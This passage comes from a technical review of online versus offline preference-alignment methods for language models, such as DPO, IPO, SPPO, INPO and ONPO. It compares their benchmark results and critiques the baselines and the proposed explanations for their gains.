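*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, is the most thorough of the early comparisons. Its online and offline runs used the same loss, IPO, and the same prompts. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model replaced human raters and relabelled four public datasets of summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena comparisons. Offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on those labels. Online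 runs first trained a preference model of the same size on the same labels, then used it to label pairs that the policy had just generated. The online runs therefore used no extra information about the golden model's preferences, and if anything used less, because their labels came from an imperfect copy of it.

Tang and colleagues plotted each policy's win rate against its KL divergence from the supervised starting model, and compared policies at equal divergence. Final scores alone would have made a poor comparison, since a policy that trains for longer or under a weaker penalty moves further from its starting point. To measure win rate, the golden model judged each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts against those of one fixed, strong policy. The researchers varied the learning rate, penalty and training length for the offline runs, and used a single configuration for the online ones.

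Performance first rose with distance and then fell, as happens when a policy starts to exploit errors in its training signal. At a given distance, the online policies generally did better, and their peak performance was higher on all four datasets. The gap was wide for summarization and helpfulness and narrower for the other two datasets.

### Coverage, quality, classification, loss and size

Tang and colleagues then tested whether the gap arises because online training uses more varied responses. They saved everything that an online run had generated and trained a new policy on it. In the original order, this reproduces the online run. In shuffled order, with the same prompts, responses and labels, the new policy did little better than ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it came close to the online result. Heavy shuffling hurt performance, but light shuffling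 didn't. Varied responses therefore weren't enough, and the policy also had to train on them at roughly the time when it was likely to produce them.

To test whether poor responses were limiting offline training, Tang and colleagues drew new pairs from a fully trained online policy, which had a very high win rate, and had the golden model label them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the starting model. IPO's theory predicts a larger improvement, but it assumes that the data cover every possible response, and a well-trained policy produces only a narrow range.

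The labeller's accuracy was a more promising explanation, but policies that classified pairs more accurately did not tend to write better responses. The separate preference models classified 70–90% of their training pairs correctly, while an offline policy, used as a classifier through its log-ratios, peaked at around 70%. Online policies were no better than chance at classifying the original pairs, yet they wrote better responses than the offline policies. Among the offline runs, there was little correlation between classification accuracy and response quality.

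Tang and colleagues also replaced IPO with "best-of-2", which fine-tunes the policy on the winner of each pair and ignores the loser. The gap between online and offline training remained, again except on Chatbot Arena, but this time the shuffled data did about as well as online training. The timing of the data seems to matter more for losses that contrast a winner with a loser. The gap narrowed only slowly as the policy grew to 3 billion and 11 billion parameters.

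Closeness to the policy was the explanation that held up. In a last set of runs, Tang and colleagues built offline datasets from different stages of online training. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked much better than pairs from two later stages, even when the later pairs had a bigger difference in quality. They concluded that on-policy sampling was fundamental, but not that offline losses must fail, since an offline loss with regularly updated data is in effect an online method.

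As evidence about training without a game, this has a catch. Tang and colleagues used a pairwise preference model, so by the theorem on online IPO, their online runs were formally solving a game, and their offline runs were not. Best-of-2 doesn't get round the problem. If two responses come from $\pi_t$, the winner is $y$ with probability

$$2\,\pi_t(y)\,p_t(y),$$

so imitating winners multiplies each response's probability by twice its win rate, which is a close relative of the self-play update. Separating fresh data from the game takes an experiment with a scalar reward.

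### Fresh data with a scalar reward

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, ran such an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much more capable model than those used in the 2024 experiments. A scalar reward model scored several responses to each user prompt, and the best and worst became a DPO pair. The only planned difference between the runs was how often the model that generated the responses received the latest weights: never, every few updates ("semi-online"), or after every update. In a parallel experiment on mathematics, the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

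They also ran GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. It uses no preference pairs. The table shows percentages, with GPT-4 Turbo judging AlpacaEval and GPT-4o judging Arena-Hard.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
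| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| DPO, new weights every update | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO, fully online | 75.2 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

Fresh responses added 30 points on AlpacaEval and 5 on Math500, even though the training signals were a scalar reward and a correctness check, neither of which can produce a preference cycle. This is the best evidence that the online gain doesn't need a game, and it extends Tang and colleagues' finding to a stronger model and a different kind of training signal.

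The result for light shuffling also held up in work by Lanchantin and colleagues, who found semi-online training about level with fully online training. On mathematics, even 100 updates between refreshes of the sampling model did not hurt performance. Arena-Hard was a partial exception, since refreshing every 10 updates scored 7 points below refreshing every update, although refreshing every 5 almost closed that gap. With their settings for general instructions, training was unstable at 100 updates between refreshes.

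This matters for the game-based methods because they rarely sample new responses from the current model. With only three rounds, SPPO may well miss some of the gain from online data, as may its iterative DPO baseline.

The 30 points probably overstate what refreshing would add in a typical run. Lanchantin and colleagues trained on only 1,000 general prompts for 1,500 updates, or about 47 passes over the prompts. That gives an offline run plenty of time to learn all it can from the starting model's responses. Responses also grew longer during online training, because the reward model favours length. Selecting checkpoints by length-adjusted reward limits this effect but doesn't remove it. With GPT-4o as judge, the AlpacaEval gap was smaller, at a little over 20 points.

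### Why fresh responses would help

In theory, sampling from the current model shouldn't help. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that sampling from a model cannot create information about what people prefer, and that fitting a reward model first can only lose some. (Gokul Swamy also led the work on SPO.) The paper proves that fitting a reward model and then optimizing a policy against it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the comparisons, provided that both steps find their exact optimum and that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions. This holds regardless of the amount or coverage of the data. With a reference policy, the direct method is DPO, and the equivalence also requires that the policy class contain the best policy. The proof assumes the Bradley–Terry model.

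Any online advantage must therefore arise because one of these conditions fails, and exact optimization is an obvious candidate. Suppose the dataset holds one winner and one loser for a prompt, each with probability 0.01 under the reference, and all other responses share the remaining 0.98. Because DPO's loss depends only on the margin, a policy that gives the winner 0.02 and the loser 0.002 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.001 and 0.0001. The second policy has moved almost all of the pair's probability to responses that nobody labelled, and its loss is the same whether those responses are good or terrible.

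Something like this happened in Tang and colleagues' runs, where the dataset's winning responses became less likely under every method, with the steepest drop offline. On-policy training corrects a model's own errors because, if those unlabelled responses become common under the online policy, the next batch will contain them and the annotator will mark the bad ones down.

Song and colleagues (2024) show theoretically in *The Importance of Online Data* that offline methods such as DPO need data covering all the responses a policy might give, while online reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can work with data covering only those near the reference policy. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove that, in an idealized setting, DPO never changes the probability of a good response that is missing from the data. A real network shares parameters across responses,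 so that probability will change, but without a label on the missing response to guide it.

Error correction has another meaning in robotics and control, where a learner discovers how to recover from its mistakes by acting for itself. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this applies to language models. A language model can only append text, so unless it learns to backtrack, it has no obvious way to recover from a bad sentence halfway through a response.

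Swamy and colleagues prefer the explanation that, for many tasks, recognizing a good answer is simpler than writing one. A reward model can then learn a fairly simple rule from the comparisons, and online training only has to search among the policies that are best under some simple rule. Offline DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the same comparisons through complicated implicit rewards. In their summarization experiments, they used DPO as the optimizer for both approaches and trained the reward model from the same checkpoint on the same data. They found evidence that none of three alternatives is the full explanation: that online methods stay closer to the reference, that on-policy samples make the optimization easier, and that reward models can learn from a wider range of data. They don't claim to have ruled out any of these as a contributor.

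The judging account fits Tang and colleagues' finding that separate preference models classify better than policies of the same size. It explains less of Lanchantin and colleagues' result, because they used the same trained reward model to label both the offline and online responses. Their runs differed in which responses were labelled, which suggests that coverage mattered more.

### When the policy's own responses are the wrong data

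*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar et al., 2024) argues for on-policy sampling in general, but Tang and colleagues note that it also identifies an exception. Sampling from the policy brings no clear gain when the offline data already contain the responses that the reward model rates highest.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, tested this more systematically. They trained several models with DPO for two rounds, drawing each round's responses from either UltraFeedback, a public dataset, or the model itself. PairRM, the small preference model that Wu and colleagues used for SPPO, labelled all the pairs. They scored the models by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

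| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Dataset | – | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | – | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Dataset | Dataset | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Dataset | Own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own | Dataset | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own | Own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama-3 had already been through extensive post-training, and its own responses were better training data than the dataset in every round. Zephyr, which started from supervised fine-tuning only, did much better at first when trained on the dataset, and then gained a great deal from its own responses. Phi-2 never benefited more from its own responses than from the dataset.

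Sun and colleagues describe two stages of alignment, an early one in which a model needs diverse data and a later one in which it needs high-quality data. Their test for the stage suggests a plainer reading. PairRM compares the model's own responses with the dataset's, and whichever side wins more often should supply the training data. Before training, the model's responses won 62% of these comparisons for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. On-policy data mostly helped when they were the better data. (The rule failed once, for a Zephyr model that had already trained on its own responses.)

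One of their controls roughly separates the benefit of better responses from the benefit of matching the policy. After its first round on the dataset, Zephyr reached a length-corrected win rate of 23.8% with more of the dataset, 29.3% with responses from Llama-3 and 33.3% with its own. So better responses from a different model accounted for more than half of the 9.5-point advantage. The remaining 4 points appear only after the length correction, since the raw win rates were practically equal, at 37.0% with Llama-3's responses and 36.9% with Zephyr's own.

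Pan and colleagues reach a similar view from experiments that start with offline DPO. They took a supervised model that scored 12.7% on AlpacaEval and trained it on UltraFeedback prompts with pairs chosen by a strong reward model. Offline DPO on the best pairs scored 36.5%. Replacing the best winners with poor ones, while keeping the same losers, cut the score to 25.8%, whereas changing only the losers moved it by at most 3 points. Plain supervised training on the best winners scored 35.8%, and DPO with those same fixed winners and freshly sampled losers scored only 37.6%. Sampling only the losers from the current policy therefore adds little. This matches their theory, which predicts that for small $\beta$ the gradient is approximately that of supervised training on the winners plus a KL penalty.

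Mixing some on-policy data into the offline pairs helped more. A 10% share raised the score of one offline run from 34.5% to 39.4%, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% in a run where the offline winners were poor. A 20% share did no better than 10% in either case.

This is hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' finding that high-quality responses did not make offline training work well. The two studies' models differ tenfold in size, and Tang and colleagues took both responses in each pair from one well-trained policy, which leaves little contrast to learn from. But their pairs from two different stages did have contrast and also worked badly. My best guess is that good offline responses help only if the policy can already produce something like them, though neither experiment tests this directly.

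Newer work hasn't overturned the general preference for on-policy data. *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual tuning, replaced a 9-billion-parameter model's own responses with those of a smaller model and kept the rest of the pipeline fixed. DPO on the smaller model's responses gained at most 1.7 points over the starting model and often nothing, whereas DPO on the model's own responses had improved results in 10 of 14 settings. *CroCo* attributes the difference to the source of the data rather than its quality. Given Sun and colleagues' control, that conclusion seems too strong to draw from swapping in one other model.

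### Offline DPO, online DPO and a Nash objective side by side

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is unusual in reporting all three steps in one setting. It adapts INPO to diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise in stages. Hu, Bai and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and used five automatic scorers to measure how often its images beat those from the model before fine-tuning. The last two columns show the gains from offline to online DPO and from online DPO to the Nash objective.

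| Scorer | Offline DPO | Online DPO | Nash objective | Online gain | Nash gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 73.3 | 77.4 | 81.6 | +4.1 | +4.2 |
| HPSv2 | 69.8 | 82.5 | 84.6 | +12.7 | +2.1 |
| CLIP | 57.1 | 60.0 | 60.3 | +2.9 | +0.3 |
| ImageReward | 61.7 | 81.0 | 85.1 | +19.3 | +4.1 |
| Aesthetic Score | 63.4 | 73.4 | 80.8 | +10.0 | +7.4 |
| Average | 65.1 | 74.9 | 78.5 | +9.8 | +3.6 |

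On average, going online accounts for nearly three quarters of the total improvement, but that share is unreliable because the five scorers that labeled the online training data also supply the final results. For online training, Hu and colleagues generated eight images per prompt, ranked them by each scorer, and averaged the ranks to pick a winner and a loser. The offline run appears to have used the human choices that come with the Pick-a-Pic dataset. The online run therefore got both fresh images and direct training on the measures used to grade it.

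The offline DPO baseline also looks weak. Supervised training on the dataset's preferred images averaged 71.4%, 6 points above offline DPO, although Hu and colleagues write that supervised training underperforms the preference-based methods. A better offline run would shrink online DPO's advantage. However, they generated the online images with only 10 denoising steps, and the quality was so poor that supervised training on the winners averaged 50.9%, no better than the untrained model. Online DPO learned a good deal from the same kind of images, presumably because it also learns from the losers.

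The Nash gain is cleaner, since both online runs used the same procedure for generating and ranking images. It hardly tests cyclic preferences, though, because averaged ranks rule out a cycle within a group, as GPT-4's ratings did for DNO. Hu and colleagues also replaced INPO's squared loss with DPO's logistic one, so the reference model is the only difference from online DPO. Online DPO measures its log-ratios against the original model, while the Nash version measures them against an equal blend of the original and previous models. Even a blend with one ninth from the previous model raised the average ImageReward score from 0.69 to 0.80. The equal blend was the best of six settings they compared on these same measures. Across two image models and three sets of prompts, the average Nash gain ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 points.

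### The size of the online gain

Several of these comparisons can be set beside the claims for games only on AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3 scored 6.3 points higher after one round and 16.7 higher after two when trained on its own responses instead of the dataset's. Zephyr scored 7.1 points lower when it used its own responses in the first round, but 9.5 higher when it used them in the second if the first had used the dataset's. Pan and colleagues gained 4.9 points by adding a few on-policy responses to good offline data. Lanchantin and colleagues' 30 points come from a different comparison, because their offline run already used the model's own responses and would count as one long on-policy round in Sun and colleagues' terms.

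SPPO's lead of 2.1 points over iterative DPO is smaller than any of these. Iterative DPO gained 9.3 points over the starting model, and SPPO gained 11.4. A modest difference in how well the two runs used their fresh data could produce that gap. INPO's lead of 14.1 points, however, is nearly as large as the whole benefit that Llama-3 got from two rounds of its own responses, and Zhang and colleagues' baseline was already online, so fresh sampling alone can't account for it.

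## Game-based and reward-based losses on the same online data

SPPO and iterative DPO both train on fresh responses. If they also take their labels from the same preference model, any difference between their scores must come from the loss, the reference policy or the tuning. The SPPO experiments come closest to this comparison. They also include iterative IPO, which aims at the same Nash policy as SPPO but uses a different loss.

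### SPPO against iterative DPO

Wu and colleagues started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and used only the prompts from UltraFeedback, with a different third in each round to limit overfitting. The policy generated five responses to each prompt, and PairRM, which has only 0.4 billion parameters, picked the best and worst. PairRM gives each pair of responses a relative score, and these scores need not be transitive.

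The iterative DPO and IPO baselines followed the same steps with a different loss. Wu and colleagues tuned all three methods by their average PairRM win rate on held-out prompts. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the starting model scored 17.11.

| Loss | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 24.79 | 26.89 | 28.53 |
| Iterative DPO | 23.81 | 24.23 | 22.30 |
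| Iterative IPO | 23.78 | 21.08 | 20.06 |

After one round, SPPO, DPO and IPO score within about a point of each other. SPPO then keeps improving, while DPO declines after the second round and IPO after the first. By the third round, SPPO leads DPO by 6.2 points and IPO by 8.5.

The DPO baseline is a problem because a similar run scored higher. Snorkel AI had already released a model trained with three rounds of iterative DPO from the same starting model, with PairRM labels, and Wu and colleagues copied its prompt split and its rule for choosing pairs. Snorkel's model scored 26.39 in their evaluation. Despite these shared choices, the two DPO runs ended 4.1 points apart, nearly twice SPPO's 2.1-point lead over the better one. Even the best round of Wu and colleagues' DPO run scored 2.2 points below Snorkel's model.

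Results on other benchmarks are similar. The last column is the average score on six Open LLM Leaderboard tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

| Model after round 3 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | Leaderboard average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.1 | 12.6 | 7.51 | 65.7 |
| SPPO | 28.5 | 23.3 | 7.59 | 66.4 |
| Iterative DPO, Snorkel | 26.4 | 20.7 | 7.58 | 66.3 |
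| Iterative DPO, Wu and colleagues | 22.3 | – | 7.09 | 64.5 |
| Iterative IPO, Wu and colleagues | 20.1 | – | – | 64.7 |

SPPO and Snorkel's model score almost the same on MT-Bench and the leaderboard, and SPPO is 2.6 points ahead on Arena-Hard. Wu and colleagues' DPO run made the model worse on both MT-Bench and the leaderboard. Snorkel's run did not, so using the DPO loss on this kind of data doesn't inevitably cause that decline. The comparison with Snorkel's model gives the fair estimate of SPPO's advantage, and even that advantage is only 0.8 points without the length correction, because Snorkel's responses are longer.

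SPPO's own result has held up better. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) repeated the SPPO run with its default settings and got 26.4, 28.4 and 29.2 over the first three rounds. The two papers share two authors, so this wasn't a fully independent check. The final score is close to the original, but the first-round score is 1.6 points higher. That difference between two runs of the same method is larger than the original gap between SPPO and DPO in the first round.

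The training schedule also makes the losses harder to compare. Wu and colleagues set a learning-rate schedule for 18 passes over each round's prompts, with the first tenth as a warm-up, but they kept the model from the end of the first pass. All of SPPO's training therefore took place during the warm-up, and the learning rate reached only just over half its nominal peak. Stopping early is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on how far each loss moves the policy in a single pass. The earlier Google DeepMind comparison of online and offline training addressed this by comparing policies at equal KL distance from the starting model. Wu and colleagues report no such distances, so a run that moved the policy too far, or not far enough, could look like a run with a worse loss.

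They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SPPO and raised its score from 22.9 to 38.8, a bigger gain than on Mistral, but they ran no DPO or IPO baseline for it. A rough baseline comes from Sun and colleagues, who raised the model's score from 24.6 to 44.5 with two rounds of ordinary DPO on its own responses, also using PairRM labels. Scores from the two papers are not comparable enough to rank the methods. In *S-SPPO*, changing the version of the GPT-4-based judge raised the same SPPO model's score from 38.8 to 44.8. Still, Sun and colleagues' result suggests that DPO with PairRM labels is probably less limited than the weaker Mistral baseline implies.

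### Two losses with the same ideal update

Iterative IPO performed worst, which counts against the claim that SPPO wins because it drops the Bradley–Terry assumption. Like SPPO, IPO drops that assumption and by design can reach the Nash policy.

Wu and colleagues describe iterative IPO as measuring log-ratios against the current policy $\pi_t$ and resetting that reference each round. Its loss is then INPO's without the pull towards the original model. If responses are drawn independently from $\pi_t$, the exact minimizer of this loss is the multiplicative-weights update, which SPPO also approximates. SPPO and iterative IPO are therefore based on the same game, with the same payoffs, and have the same target for the next policy. Their final scores still differed by 8.5 points, with DPO's in between.

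The largest gap in the comparison is between two game-based methods, SPPO and IPO, so the game formulation can't be the cause. The remaining differences are the form of the loss, which is per response in SPPO and per pair in IPO, and the settings used for each loss. The choice of pairs may also matter, since keeping only the best and worst of five responses distorts a pairwise loss more than SPPO's.

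The ranking changes when PairRM is the judge. Wu and colleagues used it to compare the trained models with one another, and found that SPPO and IPO both beat DPO in every round, while IPO beat SPPO in the third. PairRM's preferences are the payoffs in this game, so this is a more direct measure of how well each model does in it. SPPO and IPO have losses that target win rates and DPO doesn't, so the result is what one would expect if maximizing a win rate differs from fitting a score. PairRM's win rate guided the tuning of all three, so a different tuning goal doesn't explain DPO's lower ranking.

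On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as judge, IPO drops from first place to last. Wu and colleagues think that IPO exploited PairRM's bias towards long responses, and that SPPO benefits from stronger regularization. If they are right about the bias, exploiting it would explain both IPO's success in the game and its poor result on AlpacaEval.

### The likelihood explanation

Wu and colleagues' main explanation for SPPO's advantage, which also doesn't involve cycles, is an extra term in its loss. This term raises the winner's likelihood, whereas a pairwise loss can be reduced just by lowering the loser's. They describe this as a way to handle sparse data and credit it for SPPO's lead over IPO.

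SPPO's shortcut of estimating win rates from the training pair alone supports this indirectly. With the shortcut, the loss uses almost the same information as DPO or IPO. It includes PairRM's confidence that the winner is better, but nothing about how either response does against the rest of the policy's output. The length-controlled scores over three rounds were 23.9, 26.9 and 28.3, compared with 24.8, 26.9 and 28.5 for the full version. So SPPO keeps nearly all of its advantage over IPO without a proper estimate of the win rate against the policy, which is supposed to make the method a game. The shortcut keeps the per-response loss, which remains a good candidate for the cause of that advantage.

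This is only a possible explanation, because Wu and colleagues don't report the winners' likelihoods in their trained models or any experiment that adds the missing term to IPO or DPO. If IPO with that term matched SPPO on the same pairs, the explanation would be hard to dispute.

The explanation also fits poorly with results outside this experiment. INPO uses a pairwise loss, yet it outperformed SPPO in Zhang and colleagues' runs. The next method from largely the same team also uses a pairwise loss, and it did better still.

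### ONPO and the spread among game-based methods

That method is Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO), from *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*. It assumes that the policy changes little from one round to the next, so the latest win rates are a good forecast of the next ones. To use this forecast, ONPO trains twice on each round's pairs. The first pass updates an auxiliary policy. The second pass uses that updated policy as its reference and produces the policy that generates the next round's responses.

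With exact updates, the policy after $T$ rounds of data is

$$\pi_{T+1}(y) \propto \pi_1(y)\,\exp\Big(\eta\big[p_1(y) + \dots + p_{T-1}(y) + 2\,p_T(y)\big]\Big).$$

Plain self-play gives the same formula without the 2, so ONPO differs only in counting the most recent batch twice. In theory, this makes the best opponent's advantage over the average policy shrink in proportion to $1/T$, whereas plain self-play guarantees only $1/\sqrt{T}$.

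The experiments used two starting models and a pairwise preference model with 8 billion parameters. Each prompt had eight responses, and a knockout tournament determined the pair.

| Method | Mistral: AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | Llama-3: AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 32.0 | 22.2 | 7.35 | 28.3 | 31.9 | 8.34 |
| SPPO | 33.1 | 24.5 | 7.51 | 38.5 | 32.9 | 8.23 |
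| INPO | 35.3 | 25.3 | 7.46 | 44.2 | 37.0 | 8.28 |
| ONPO | 42.8 | 29.7 | 7.68 | 48.6 | 36.4 | 8.40 |

Every game-based method beats iterative DPO on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which is the most consistent evidence in their favour so far, but the margins vary widely. On Mistral, SPPO leads iterative DPO by 1.1 points on AlpacaEval, while ONPO leads SPPO by 9.7. On Llama-3, SPPO leads iterative DPO by 10.2 points on AlpacaEval but by only 1.0 on Arena-Hard, and on MT-Bench iterative DPO is ahead of both SPPO and INPO. The description of the experiments doesn't specify which model labelled iterative DPO's pairs, and if it was a scalar reward model, part of the gap comes from the labels rather than the loss.

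The differences among the game-based methods are easier to interpret because these methods share a preference model and all train on win rates against the current policy. Their scores still differ by about 10 points on both starting models, so optimization details change scores by as much as most of the reported improvements over DPO.

ONPO's results also reverse the ranking in Wu and colleagues' experiments, where IPO came last. ONPO minimizes the IPO loss with a moving reference in each of its two passes, and in the ONPO paper it came first, ahead of SPPO, which uses per-response targets. The two papers used different prompts, annotators and pair selection, so this doesn't refute the likelihood explanation for Wu and colleagues' runs. It does mean that pairwise squared losses are not generally worse.

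It isn't clear that the better convergence rate produced ONPO's gain. The theorem is about the average of all the policies and uses a learning rate of at most one half, whereas the experiments kept the last policy and tried learning rates between about 67 and 200. ONPO beat the best baseline throughout that range, so its lead doesn't depend on a single learning rate, but the sensitivity test didn't vary the baselines. A simpler explanation is the extra training on the newest pairs. Iterative DPO could also be given a second pass, but the comparison doesn't include that version.

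### Staying near the original model

Munos and colleagues' summarization experiments were an early hint that the opponent and the reference policy matter more than self-play itself. Plain self-play only tied with their RLHF baseline, while the best version of Nash-MD, which plays against a blend of the current and original policies, clearly beat the baseline.

Tang, Yoon and colleagues show that when the responses come from the policy being updated, Nash-MD's gradient differs from that of SPPO's squared loss in only two ways. It uses win rates against the blend, and it adds a KL penalty that ties the policy to the original model. Both changes can also be made to other losses. Calandriello and colleagues' IPO-MD, for example, uses a similar blend to generate the pairs for an IPO loss.

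*RSPO* tests the penalty by itself by adding $\lambda R(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ to SPPO's loss, while keeping SPPO's settings and the current policy as the opponent. Here $R$ measures distance from the original model. The main candidates for $R$ were reverse KL, the usual RLHF penalty; forward KL, which swaps the two distributions and so penalizes the policy for assigning low probability to responses that the original model would give; and a $\chi^2$ divergence. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval scores for the Mistral model.

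| Penalty added to SPPO | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 26.9 | 28.5 |
| $\chi^2$ | 26.7 | 28.8 | 30.0 |
| Reverse KL | 25.5 | 32.3 | 34.2 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 23.2 | 27.9 | 35.4 |

The best penalty added 6.9 points, more than SPPO's lead over either DPO run. The effect varied with the starting model and the penalty's weight. Reverse KL added 4.9 points on Llama-3-8B and 1.3 on Gemma-2-2B, while forward KL alone lowered the score by about 2 points on Llama-3. On Mistral, cutting the weight on forward KL from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the combined penalty's score from 35.4 to 32.2. Tang, Yoon and colleagues compared these settings on AlpacaEval, the same benchmark they used for the main result, so the best score is probably slightly inflated.

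The algebra behind the reverse KL penalty makes its relation to INPO plain. In practice, Tang, Yoon and colleagues estimate it by the average squared log-ratio to the original model. For a single response, the full loss is then

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\Big(\hat p_t(y) - \tfrac12\Big)\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)^2,$$

and completing the square shows that it is smallest when

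$$\log\pi(y) = \frac{\log\pi_t(y) + \lambda\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{1+\lambda} + \frac{\eta}{1+\lambda}\Big(\hat p_t(y) - \tfrac12\Big).$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value used for Mistral, each update starts from a blend of two thirds current policy and one third original model, and takes a step two thirds as long. INPO and Hu and colleagues' Nash version of online DPO start from the same kind of blend, and in the latter the blend improved results with an ordinary logistic loss. A penalty of this kind could be added directly to iterative DPO for language models, but *RSPO* does not include that baseline and compares its regularized models with the existing DPO results.

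The size of the effect is also odd. A response with a win rate of 0.7 has a target log-ratio of 200 under SPPO. If the policy has already made that response $e^{20}$ times as likely as the original model did, the penalty's pull, with $\lambda = 0.5$, is proportional to 10, against 200 for the preference term. The first round starts from the original model, so the penalty is initially zero. If the code follows the published formula, it's hard to see how such a weak pull could add more than 5 points by the second round. Stronger reverse KL penalties also made the responses longer, though a pull towards a model that writes shorter ones should do the opposite. The gain may be real, but protection against drifting too far doesn't seem to fully explain it.

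There is better evidence that drift is a problem for SPPO. Tang, Yoon and colleagues ran SPPO for nine rounds. Its score peaked at 29.2 in the third, fell to 22.9 by the eighth, and ended at 24.5. They attribute the decline to over-optimization, in which the policy increasingly exploits errors in PairRM. SPPO's score therefore rises and falls much as iterative DPO's does, but later. Wu and colleagues stopped their comparison at SPPO's peak, one round after their DPO run had peaked. After nine rounds, SPPO was back to about that DPO run's best score.

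*RSPO* also reports that SimPO, an offline method, scored 32.1 from the same Mistral model, above both SPPO runs. SimPO widens the gap between the winner's and loser's average log-probability per token. It uses a Bradley–Terry loss and has no opponent, no reference policy and no rounds of fresh sampling. Results were similar in head-to-head comparisons judged by PairRM, whose preferences define the game. The best regularized self-play model won 57% of its comparisons with SPPO, 55% with Snorkel's iterative DPO model and 50% with SimPO. It therefore only tied with the offline method, and Snorkel's model did slightly better against it than SPPO did.

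### Confident labels for near-identical responses

*S-SPPO* looks for SPPO's weakness in the preference labels. It plots PairRM's preference margin against the similarity between the winning and losing responses, as measured by a separate text-embedding model. A well-calibrated annotator should be close to 50–50 when two responses mean the same thing, but PairRM often strongly preferred one even when the similarity was above 0.9. This held for three embedding models. Because SPPO uses win rates as regression targets, a confident label on a meaningless difference produces a large update.

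The proposed remedy shrinks the target towards one half as the similarity $S$ rises:

$$\hat p_c(y) = \tfrac12 + (1 - S)\Big(\hat p(y) - \tfrac12\Big).$$

A response with an estimated win rate of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.9 to the response it is compared with gets a corrected win rate of 0.53. With $\eta = 1000$, this lowers its target log-ratio from 300 to 30. A second loss term pushes apart the model's internal representations of the winning and losing responses, so that the weaker training signal doesn't cause them to merge.

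The two changes together raised SPPO's length-controlled score from 38.8 to 41.0 on Llama-3 and from 28.5 to 30.8 on Mistral. Each gain is about as large as SPPO's lead over Snorkel's DPO model. With the other version of the judge, on Llama-3, the corrected targets alone added 1.4 points, the second term alone added 0.4, and both together added 2.7.

The claim that SPPO degenerates without this correction is much weaker. It rests on plain SPPO's declines on Llama-3 between the first and third rounds, from 31.0 to 29.8 on Arena-Hard and from 8.01 to 7.93 on MT-Bench. The paper calls the Arena-Hard drop a severe collapse, but it is only 1.2 points, and the AlpacaEval score rose by 7 over the same rounds. On Mistral, SPPO improved on all three benchmarks. The ablation also doesn't show that near-identical pairs caused the declines, because it reports only AlpacaEval, where plain SPPO wasn't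 declining.

The problem of overconfident labels does not come from the game formulation. DPO with hard labels treats every winner as certain, so it would favor one of two paraphrases just as readily, and giving such pairs less weight might help it too. *S-SPPO* provides no new test of this. It describes its iterative DPO and IPO baselines as its own implementations, but their AlpacaEval scores match Wu and colleagues' to the second decimal in every round. *RSPO* also takes its DPO figures from Wu and colleagues, so the same weak DPO run appears as a baseline in all three papers.

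## Gains when the training signal is a transitive reward model

Labels from a scalar reward model cannot contain a cycle, so any lead a game-based method has when trained on them must come from something other than handling cyclic preferences. Zhang and colleagues ran both INPO and iterative DPO with a preference model and with a reward model, and INPO kept most of its lead with the reward model.

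### Two methods and two annotators

The starting point was a Llama-3-8B model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had released it with *RLHF Workflow*, an open recipe for iterative DPO that also describes how to train a reward model and a preference model. They trained both from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same mixture of public preference data. The preference model outputs "A" or "B", and the probabilities of those two outputs give the preference.

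Zhang and colleagues trained each combination for three rounds. The table gives percentages, with length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Benchmark | Method | Reward model | Preference model | Change from using the preference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Iterative DPO | 28.3 | 28.5 | +0.2 |
| | INPO | 37.6 | 42.6 | +5.0 |
| | *INPO's lead* | +9.3 | +14.1 | +4.8 |
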